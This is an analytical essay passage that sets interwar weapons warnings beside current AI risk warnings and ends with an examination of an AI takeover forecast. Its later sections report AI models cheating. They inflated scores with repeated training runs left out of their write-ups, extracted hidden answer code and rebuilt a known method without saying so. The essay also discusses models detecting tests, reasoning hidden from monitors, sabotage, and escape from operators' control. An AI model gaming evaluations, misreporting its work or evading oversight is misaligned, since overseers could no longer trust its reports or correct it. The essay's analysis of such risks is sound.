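Published precursors are the easiest to find. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer showed audiences in Germany and the Netherlands a device that rang a bell when radio waves bounced off a ship, at distances of up to 3 kilometres. The naval authorities weren't interested. In 1933 engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories published the observation that passing aircraft made their radio signals flutter, which British Post Office engineers had also noticed. But the death ray had precursors too. In the late 1920s people working near General Electric's short-wave transmitters ran fevers, and doctors soon began heating patients this way on purpose. A reader could easily have taken those fevers as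 the first step towards a weapon. Only a calculation like Watson-Watt's could show which precursor could lead to a useful military device, and even then Hülsmeyer's demonstration came thirty years too early to help much in predicting when radar would arrive.

Several groups working on the same problem are a better sign, because each has decided separately that it is worth working on. *Innovation Without the Word* notes that Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had published a list of 148 inventions that people made independently more than once. But everything on that list worked, so it can't show how often several groups pursue something that doesn't. Holman's list of death rays, for example, has more than twenty-five claims. The useful difference is probably who was paying. Telefunken spent its own money on radar, and its rival Lorenz began similar work after learning of it, while most of the ray inventors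 wanted somebody else's money.

The third sign is a sudden end to publication. A 1940 article in Scientific American, quoted in the blog post *Don't Worry*, reported that German news about fission had "mysteriously and abruptly stopped" for some months, and raised the possibility that censors were hiding a military secret. The German army had in fact taken over uranium research in September 1939. The article nevertheless told readers not to worry, because a chain reaction in a French experiment had died out. The French had cautioned that this might be true only of their own set-up, and they turned out to be right. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

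When scientists stop publishing on a subject, their silence can show that they are keeping a secret without showing what it is. Flyorov was right, but someone who made the same inference about Germany would have badly overestimated how close it was to a bomb, as many Allied scientists did. German chemists reportedly noticed that American journals had stopped discussing certain insecticides, and suspected that the Americans had discovered nerve agents too. The Americans had not, and were probably protecting their work on DDT.

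### What outsiders can't see in AI

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December came from tests of unreleased models, and Anthropic's partners were using Mythos while the public could not. It is possible to estimate roughly how much this matters. Suppose a company keeps a model for six months before releasing it, and time horizons double every 3.6 months:

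2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The company's best model could then handle tasks about three times as long as those that any model available to outsiders for testing can handle. With a three-month delay, the tasks would be 1.8 times as long. Both delays are assumptions, and the gap would be smaller for a company that releases its models quickly.

Tests can also understate what a model can do, even when the testers have the right model. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the testers may report that the model can't carry out the attack. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Recent models also show more signs of detecting when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

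When AI companies stop publishing their methods, that is weak evidence of danger. They stopped describing how they build their best models years ago, and they would want to keep those methods from competitors whether or not the models were dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Separate groups making the same discovery is more informative. If Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in current cryptography within a short time, a third group with similar models may well find them too, and it might not tell anyone. But the two companies are less independent than the radar engineers of the 1930s were, because researchers move between AI companies and read much of the same work.

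### Disclosures that would help

Companies already make some useful disclosures, voluntarily or because a law requires them. System cards are the most regular of these. They are most convincing where they report something unflattering, since a company has little reason to make that up. Their main weakness is that a company usually publishes one when it releases a model, so the public learns little about a model that stays inside the company.

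Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Outsiders can't see other people's conversations with Claude, so they could hardly have found the five worrying cases of biological research that Anthropic reported in September 2026. Companies could report accidents in training too. Suppose a company accidentally penalises a model whenever it mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would be falsely reassured. Outsiders would probably never know unless the company told them.

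Public institutes can compare companies and test models that the public can't use. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos in April, and its results gave the public evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's own claims. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the institute's earlier trend in hacking ability. A single company's system card would be unlikely to show that the jump wasn't limited to one company.

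None of these disclosures regularly shows the public how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best released one. At a minimum, a company could say that its disclosures are incomplete, as the American National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics did in the letter that opened its annual report for 1940. The Committee told the president that the report "does not disclose the full scope of the Committee's work", because more and more of its results were secret (National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, 1941). This warned readers that the report was incomplete without revealing the secrets. An AI company could also report every few months how its strongest internal model scores on a few named tests, without giving away its methods. A public institute would then have to run the model itself, because if it only asked the company, it might get the same sort of answer that Kühnhold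 got from Telefunken.

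## Deciding what to do before the claim is settled

When the Air Ministry paid for radar experiments in 1935, nobody knew whether radar would work well enough to matter in a war. The ministry could have wasted its money on a useless device, or turned down one that could have helped save London. Anyone deciding how to respond to a warning can make the same two kinds of mistake. One is to act on a false alarm, a warning of a danger that never arrives, and lose whatever the response used up or damaged. The other is a miss, which allows harm that a response would have prevented.

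A miss is usually far more expensive, but a government may hear dozens of warnings for every one that comes true, and it can't act on them all. The simplest rule is to act if

chance of the danger × loss the response would avoid > cost of the response

Dividing the cost by the avoidable loss gives the break-even chance, which is the lowest chance at which the response is worth its cost.

### From a calculation to a weapons programme

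The rule favours responses that are cheap and that people can reverse if the warning turns out to be wrong. This ranking is an inference from the interwar cases:

| Response | Interwar example | Cost if the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Watson-Watt's reply about death rays, 1935 | A few days' work |
| A trial | The flight near Daventry, 1935 | A small sum, which at least settles a doubt |
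| An option on supplies | Belgian uranium ore, 1939 | The price of the option |
| Civil protection | Masks, shelters and vaccines | A large sum, though some of it is useful anyway |
| A weapons programme | Anthrax and the atomic bomb | A new weapon that rivals may copy |

Civil protection can do more damage than its place in the table suggests. In September 1939 British hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients to make room for air-raid casualties, who didn't arrive in large numbers for another year.

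The cheap responses should come first because their results affect whether the expensive ones are likely to be worth the money. Watson-Watt's calculation made trials of a radio death ray unnecessary, and the Daventry flight made it reasonable to spend more on radar.

### £10,000 for radar

In 1937, when the Committee of Imperial Defence expected 1.8 million air-raid casualties, it put the cost of compensating them at £120 million, as Titmuss records in *The Expected Consequences*. Suppose, as an illustration, that radar would have cut this by a tenth:

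£120 million × 0.1 = £12 million

£10,000 / £12 million ≈ 1 in 1,200

The £10,000 that Dowding provided was therefore worth spending if there was at least a 1 in 1,200 chance that war would come and radar would save that much. Nobody did this calculation at the time, and the £120 million estimate came two years after the decision.

The forecast of deaths was about ten times too high. If the compensation was also ten times too high, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 120, which was still easy to meet for anyone who had read Watson-Watt's calculation. The break-even calculation also leaves out property damage. A government committee thought bombs might do £550 million of damage in the first three weeks of a war. It assumed £35,000 per ton of bombs, the rate for the worst year of the First World War, although the rate for the whole war was £14,250. At the lower rate, the estimate would have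 been about £224 million. Even without counting casualties, preventing a tenth of that damage would have justified spending £10,000 at odds of about 1 in 2,200.

A Treasury official could fairly have objected that £10,000 would pay only for experiments, and that the radar stations would cost much more. Suppose the stations cost £2 million. If the ministry had to commit all of it at the start to save £12 million, it would need about a 1 in 6 chance of success. If it could experiment first and build only if the experiments succeeded, it would be risking £10,000 for a net saving of £10 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance would then be enough, assuming the experiments reliably showed whether radar worked. A good trial therefore lets a government pursue an unlikely idea while risking little money.

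### Uranium ore at 100,000 to 1

At Tizard's odds of 100,000 to 1 against a uranium bomb, the same £10,000 would need an avoidable loss of

£10,000 × 100,000 = £1,000 million

This is more than the official estimates for compensation and property damage combined, and roughly a fifth of what Britain earned in a year. But if Germany had been the only country with atomic bombs, Britain could easily have lost more. At Fermi's 10%, the avoidable loss would need to be only £100,000. The two men's odds differed by a factor of about 10,000, yet both could have supported spending £10,000 if they thought it would prevent a defeat.

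The richest known uranium ore came from the Belgian Congo, where the company Union Minière mined it. In May 1939 Tizard met Edgar Sengier, who ran the company, and asked him for an option on the ore, which would have cost the British government little. Sengier declined. Tizard warned him that the ore could bring catastrophe to both their countries if an enemy got hold of it. Britain didn't buy the company's stocks of ore, but the Air Ministry obtained about a ton of uranium oxide for George Thomson's experiments in London.

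These decisions were sensible given Tizard's odds. The experiments were worth doing because they could show whether the odds were wrong, and an option would have cost little. Even buying some of the ore would have been less wasteful than it sounds, since the ore contained valuable radium and potters and glassmakers used uranium as a colouring. However, Britain gave up on the ore too easily after Sengier refused. In 1940 German troops overran Belgium and captured more than 1,000 tons of uranium compounds. Sengier had about 1,200 tons of rich ore shipped from the Congo to New York that year, and the American bomb project bought it in 1942. If Tizard's warning influenced him, it did more good than the option could have done, and it cost nothing.

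Multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss is easy to abuse. An inventor whose ray had one chance in a million of working could justify asking for £10,000 by saying it would prevent £10,000 million in losses. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a million by intuition. A ministry that paid every such inventor would have had less money for radar. The ranking helps because the ministry could ask for a calculation first and refuse to fund a trial until it had seen a good one.

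### Steed's germs

In July 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of The Times, published an article about secret German plans for air war. The Spectator's *Poison Germs in War* reports his claim that a department of the German War Office had been experimenting in Paris and London since 1931. Holman describes the supposed tests in *The Wickham Steed affair in popular culture*. German agents were said to have released harmless bacteria around Underground and Metro stations in July 1933 to find out whether germs from bombs dropped on the streets would reach people sheltering below.

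The Wanganui Chronicle's *Modern Warfare* (1934) reported that experts had examined the documents and saw no reason to doubt that at least several were genuine. *War Horrors* reported that an official German statement called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity". When an MP asked what the government would do, Baldwin replied that Germany had denied the story and that officials were already keeping the Underground's vulnerability "under constant observation" (Hansard (1934)).

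The experts were wrong to focus on whether the papers were genuine, because a genuine document can describe a worthless experiment. In 1992 the epidemiologist Martin Hugh-Jones studied what was still known about the papers and found that the experiments had no proper controls, so they couldn't have shown how bacteria spread. He suspected that overenthusiastic students on a German course about biological warfare had carried them out without orders. The papers may also have been forgeries, but nobody can check now because Steed apparently destroyed them in 1939.

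The British government nevertheless took germ warfare more seriously after the article and eventually began stockpiling vaccines. In France, the press stories led scientists to run their own tests in the Paris Metro, according to Davison's *The Role of Scientific Discovery* (2005). Hitler had banned offensive research and the German programme was small, but Davison concludes that exaggerated ideas of it were a major reason for the French programme and later for the Allied ones.

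Frederick Banting, a discoverer of insulin, gave a warning like Steed's in September 1937, when he told the head of Canada's National Research Council that Germany was ready to use biological weapons. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*, a history of diabetes treatment, says nobody could ever demonstrate that it was. Banting went on to plan attacks on German livestock, crops, food and water, and in November 1939 he gave an updated plan to Hankey, by then a British minister. In 1942 British scientists began testing anthrax bombs on sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island that the government didn't declare safe until 1990.

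It was reasonable to suspect Germany. During the First World War, its agents had infected horses and mules in several countries with the animal diseases anthrax and glanders. France, Japan and the Soviet Union all had germ-weapon programmes between the wars, so the danger was real even though Steed had the wrong country. Officials in 1934 couldn't have known about Hitler's ban, and wouldn't have trusted it if they had.

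However, this evidence supported some responses much better than others. The vaccines would have been useful even if Steed had invented the story, because officials also feared that bombs would break sewers and water mains and spread typhoid. A test with harmless bacteria could show how vulnerable the Underground was, whoever might attack it. The anthrax bombs were harder to justify because they had little use unless an enemy had similar weapons, and Britain might have deterred a germ attack with the gas it already had.

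### Fear of bombing in 1938

The false alarm about a knock-out blow also affected diplomacy. In September 1938 Hitler demanded part of Czechoslovakia, and the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany three times to negotiate. Between flights he told his cabinet that he had looked down on London from his aeroplane and imagined a German bomber following the same route. Officials had been discussing a police request for 17,000 soldiers to prevent panic and control the crowds leaving London. Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences* quotes Churchill's later remark that the air weapon had become "obsessive in men's minds". At the end of the month Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler have the territory.

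Germany couldn't have delivered the blow that Chamberlain feared. That same September a German air force general, Hellmuth Felmy, reported that a decisive air war against Britain was impossible with the forces and bases he had. If the exaggerated forecast helped bring about the Munich agreement, the Czechs suffered most of the resulting harm, losing their border defences and, six months later, their independence. A break-even calculation that included only British losses would have left out that harm.

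Titmuss defends the planners, arguing that they had a duty to consider the worst and couldn't have known how weak the attack would be. Chamberlain's defenders add that the delay gave Britain time to build fighters and finish its radar chain. But Germany also used the year to rearm and captured Czech tanks and factories. Historians still disagree about who gained more from the delay, and about how much the bomber mattered compared with French reluctance to fight and the general dread of another war.

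### A race against a rival who was hardly running

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that a similar mistake lay behind the American atomic project. Scientists such as Szilard supported it because they believed they were racing Hitler. Germany decided in June 1942 not to make a serious attempt at a bomb, partly because its physicists expected the work to take too long to affect the war. Belfield concludes that the project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. He sees the same pattern in the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, although American intelligence could find only four in 1961.

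The scientists' fear was reasonable when the project began, because the German army was researching uranium and had captured the Belgian supply. Roosevelt approved the American project in October 1941, eight months before the German decision, so there might have been a race then. Even Fermi's 10% would have justified starting, because wrongly dismissing the threat could have meant losing the war.

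The way the project continued is harder to defend. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because his reason for joining had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. By then the United States had spent most of the two billion dollars and had other reasons to want the weapon. Governments can stop a costly programme more easily if they decide at the start what evidence would lead them to end it, and keep looking for that evidence.

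Belfield's examples don't show how often races are imaginary, because he chose cases where the fear was mistaken. He acknowledges errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would take a decade to build its own bomb, when it took four years. His advice to find out whether there is a race before joining it applies to both kinds of error, and spying on a rival costs far less than building a bomb.

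### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published policies under which they are supposed to add safeguards when tests suggest that a model is close to a threshold. A threshold is a dangerous capability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.

In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4, including filters for dangerous questions about weapons. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. If it had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, someone might have used the model to cause harm first. The later laboratory trial with models from about that time found no clear benefit to beginners, so the protections may have been unnecessary. If so, they did fairly little harm. The filters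 sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic could have relaxed them after more reassuring tests.

In the biosecurity experts' forecasts for 2028, safeguards and DNA screening cut the chance of a major epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. As an illustration, with 100,000 deaths in such an epidemic:

(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850 deaths avoided on average

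If the chance of AI reaching that ability by then were only one in ten, the figure would be 85. That figure would still justify considerable expense, although it rests entirely on experts' guesses. The weakness of the companies' policies is that each company sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has passed. This is closer to the demonstration in Matthews's own laboratory than to the engine test the ministry offered him.

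### Auditors and bills

Outside auditors could help with this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed with the American government to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The controls are meant to stop models reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for these controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

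These commitments require little of companies and are easy to reverse, so even a slight belief in the danger would justify them. They are also weak, because they are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise on 31 December by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet seen a model. The audits will be worth much more if the auditors choose their own tests and publish what they find.

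Congress has stronger proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
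- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period:

2^(18/3.6) = 2⁵ = 32

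If a model could do a week's work when the delay began, its successors would be able to do 32 weeks' work by the time the rules applied. Lawmakers could shorten the delay for measures that need little preparation, such as testing, and keep it for those that need more.

If a government halts a model's release and the warning proves false, it can lift the order, and people lose only the benefit they would have had from the model in the meantime. If a company releases an open-weight model and the warning proves true, nobody can take the model back. This is a good reason to make the power to halt releases available early. But a delay can hold back defenders who would have used the model to find software flaws, and people may stop listening to a regulator that issues many false alarms.

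### Preparing for more than one danger

Some responses are worthwhile even if the warning that prompted them is false. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that these should be central. They say society needs many defences, and making AI systems behave as intended is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think controlling a few companies is enough. Closed models' short lead over open-weight ones supports them on this point.

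Their argument is useful because people who disagree about AI can still accept it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital spends $100,000 a year on backups and on practising without its computers. An outage would cost it $5 million more without this preparation, and ordinary criminals and faulty updates cause one in 3% of years:

0.03 × $5 million = $150,000 a year

The preparation is worth its cost even if AI adds nothing to the danger. Any extra attacks made possible by AI would strengthen the case for it.

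Applying the same test to other responses gives this list, which is an inference and not Kapoor and colleagues' own:

| Response | If the warning about AI is false |
|---|---|
| Independent tests of models | Worthwhile, because they replace guesses with results |
| Faster software repairs and backups | Worthwhile, because criminals already attack computers |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Worthwhile, because people could misuse it without AI |
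| Outside audits | Probably worthwhile if they also look for ordinary faults |
| Filters on biology questions | A small loss for legitimate users |
| Halting a model | The loss of its benefits for as long as the halt lasts |
| Racing a rival to build a dangerous system | Harmful, because the race may create the danger |

Resilience has become a fashionable word, so people can easily apply it to almost any project. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. Anyone spending money on resilience should be able to name a failure it would make less harmful and a way to measure the improvement, such as how many days a hospital could treat patients with its network down.

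Resilience is also slow to build. Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI has effects. If they are right, it will also limit how fast defences can be built. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are already adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. More money may not speed up the defences much if there aren't enough people to make the repairs, as with the software flaws that Anthropic's models found.

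## Judging a warning of AI takeover, and the limits of the comparison

On 9 November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened three nights of public lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover as he defines it (Wells 2026, *Driverless*), AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the American military.

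Christiano knows the subject well. He helped invent the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, led OpenAI's work on making systems do what people intend, and later headed AI safety at an American government institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security. This would cost OpenAI a great deal, so marketing is a poor explanation for his warning. But Wise's study found that experts had little advantage as forecasters, so his standing doesn't prove him right.

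### Splitting the warning

The warning fits the five-part list, with some changes:

1. Machines can in principle pursue goals well enough to overpower people.
2. Some system becomes that capable.
3. It does so by November 2029.
4. Somebody runs the system and lets it reach the computers, money or people it would need.
5. The system uses its ability against the wishes of its operators, and nobody can stop it.

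Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die" in an AI takeover, but he would consider it terrible even if everybody lived, because people would no longer decide their own future. A critic who showed that the machines would have no reason to kill anyone would answer only part of his warning.

"High risk" is vague, and Christiano admitted it was hard to put a number on it. He then said that if development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is lower, because he hopes governments will slow development. The forecast is conditional, so if governments impose strict limits in 2027 and no takeover has happened by 2029, it will not have been tested.

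Even without any limits, the outcome would be weak evidence. Three years without a takeover would favour someone who had called it impossible over Christiano by only a factor of two. The parts of the warning are much more informative, because people can check several of them before 2029.

### Calculating with Christiano's own numbers

A week after the first lecture, Christiano gave more figures in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. He also sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he means AI systems much better than people at almost everything.

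These numbers are roughly consistent with the coin flip. A constant risk that adds up to 50% over three years is

1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21% a year

which is "significantly more" than 10%, and he expects much of the risk to come later than the first year. The numbers also imply something he didn't state. If a takeover requires superintelligence, then at full speed

chance of takeover once superintelligence exists > 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3

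So he apparently thinks that if superintelligence arrives within the year, there is a more than 30% chance it would lead to a takeover that same year. Someone who accepts his dates but trusts the developers' safeguards has reason to dispute this number but not the one-in-three estimate.

This arithmetic doesn't show that his figures are right. The time horizons METR measures are growing quickly, and Epoch AI has found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index of AI capabilities since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. But no score on either scale marks the point at which a system could overpower people, so extending these trends can't give a date for a takeover.

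Long extrapolations have also proved both too high and too low. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he modeled the spread of the internet with a curve that levels off. He expected use to settle at about 72%, though he presented the figure as a rough notion. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

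### Asking AI to invent a training method

Christiano's short timelines depend heavily on AI doing AI research. If AI systems could design better systems, and those could design still better ones, progress might become very fast, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. People can test this part of the warning most directly, because they already know how to judge research.

Epoch AI's test, which Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe, asked whether a model could match a recent human invention it had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method by which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new training method. They then compared the gains over the same starting method:

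score = gain from the AI's method / gain from the human method

If the human method raised a test result by 10 points, for example, an AI method that raised it by 1.5 points would score 15%. Sol scored 15%, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. A more generous marking gives Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, and the 15% score compares the AI and human methods after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

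Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that some would score higher by chance, and reporting the higher scores. In its working, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Anyone who read only the write-ups would have thought that both models had succeeded.

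In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on less clearly defined problems, the main questions from two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power. The researchers who had written the papers then graded its results as conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its results scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

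The agent's mistakes are more informative than its marks. It proposed ideas close to the human authors' ideas, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent, although the papers fell short of its own standard. A second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

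Two papers are a very small sample, and the markers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor, have argued elsewhere that people and organisations will limit how fast AI changes the world, so this result supports a view they already held. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, and the rejection of its work is weak evidence about models released since.

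Later models have done better on Epoch AI's test, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, which made the test easier. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without disclosing this, and neither model matched the original. These results suggest that carrying out a known idea is still difficult for AI. Epoch AI will need to test the newer models on another unpublished idea to find out whether they could have invented the method themselves.

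### Faster research at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for Christiano's view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

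If progress has doubled, AI would then be adding 0.8 times the old pace, and other causes 0.2 times. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. At 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

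A small experiment points the same way. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers assigned people at random to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight:

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one on a single task with a measurable goal, not how much faster research as a whole becomes.

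These results don't contradict the two failed attempts at independent research. Suppose AI did its part of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. Then

speed-up = 1 / share of the work left to people

If engineering takes half the time and AI does all of it, research goes twice as fast, even if AI cannot choose good questions. A tenfold speed-up requires people's share of the work to fall to a tenth. The lack of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI could therefore hold back an intelligence explosion even while AI makes researchers much more productive. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) makes the more limited claim that AI can already automate a major part of the work and speed up the people doing it. Its author, Jack Clark, is a co-founder of Anthropic, but METR's findings support this claim.

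What happens next depends on whether that last share shrinks. Mowshowitz stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck seems likely to prevent further acceleration, and thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. METR (2026) was more cautious about one model, Claude Mythos 5.2. On 23 September it judged the model substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon also lists both of its thresholds for AI research as not reached.

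Developers' reassurances also need checking. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. METR reviewed the August version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

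Economists raise a doubt that none of these tests addresses. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that, across many fields, the results from a given amount of research halve about every 13 years, as the easier discoveries run out. Doubling the speed of research would make up for 13 years of that decline. But if AI uses up the easy discoveries faster, the decline will speed up, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

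### From capability to control

Superintelligent systems wouldn't take over if they did what their operators wanted, or if the operators could switch them off. Christiano doubts that either condition will hold. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that training rewards AI systems for scoring well, which isn't always the same as helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

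There is good evidence that AI systems sometimes game their scores by means that the people in charge would forbid. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Epoch AI's repeated training runs are a similar example.

Cheating on a test does not show that an AI system could seize power. Matthews's demonstration at 15 yards had the same weakness, but a physicist could calculate how much more power his ray would need at four miles. No similar formula connects cheating on a software task with resisting a company that is trying to shut the system down. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of its Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging its work was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot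 Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Like Rutherford's denial, that reassurance was about the means available at the time, and Anthropic's newer models are far more capable.

Researchers are working on defences, but even supporters don't claim to have proved that they work. Christiano thinks better grading and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models. After that, he gives no single existing approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in June that companies' plans might work but that compelling evidence was missing. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years.

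Companies can also stop, but Christiano worries that they would find this hard because a rival could steal their models or methods and carry on. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He thinks better security would take months, possibly six to 12. He also sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would leave defenders almost no spare time. He admits that few people share his view that algorithm research should pause.

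### A verdict on each part

Critics mostly dispute different parts of the warning. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that only biology can produce real intelligence, but a machine could overpower people without being intelligent in Searle's sense. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are relevant to the second and third parts. The argument by Kapoor and colleagues about slow institutions is relevant to the last two, because a system that can act only through people has to wait for them.

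| Part | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Likely, since no known law rules it out | A convincing limit on what machines can do |
| Capable enough | Not yet, because AI still does poorly at open-ended research | Experts repeatedly accepting an AI's answers to unpublished questions |
| By November 2029 | Open, because progress is fast but no measure reaches as far as takeover | A year in which research at several companies speeds up further, or stops doing so |
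| Running with enough access | Plausible, because companies already give AI wide access and security is weak | Outside attackers failing to steal a model or its methods |
| Takes control and keeps it | The least supported part | A system surviving outside its operators' control while they try to stop it, or much better evidence that training prevents this |

The pattern resembles the interwar forecasts, in which claims about machines were more accurate than claims about their effects. Still, putting the chance of a takeover at zero would repeat the sort of mistake Tizard made about uranium, when he gave odds that nobody had the knowledge to support. The evidence on AI research justifies more tests and better security, but it doesn't show whether Christiano's 50% estimate is closer to the truth than a much lower figure.

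### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The death ray had no aims of its own, so an examiner who supplied the engine and watched the inventor didn't have to worry that the ray would behave differently in a test. With AI, examiners have to guard against the system as well as its maker. This makes warnings harder to judge and weakens the controlled test, the most useful step between the wars. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. AI systems often leave a written record, which partly makes up for this difficulty. Epoch AI's researchers learned from the models' own working that the repeated runs were a way to inflate the scores.

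Copying software costs almost nothing, which mainly weakens the estimates of harm and the allowance for defences. The Air Staff could count German bombers, but a thief who steals one AI model can run as many copies as he has computers for. Steady losses can destroy a bomber fleet, whereas deleting 5% of the copies achieves little if the rest can replace them. Anyone judging a warning can still measure the processors and electricity that running copies need. Copying also makes tests easier to repeat. Matthews had the only ray, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run the same test again.

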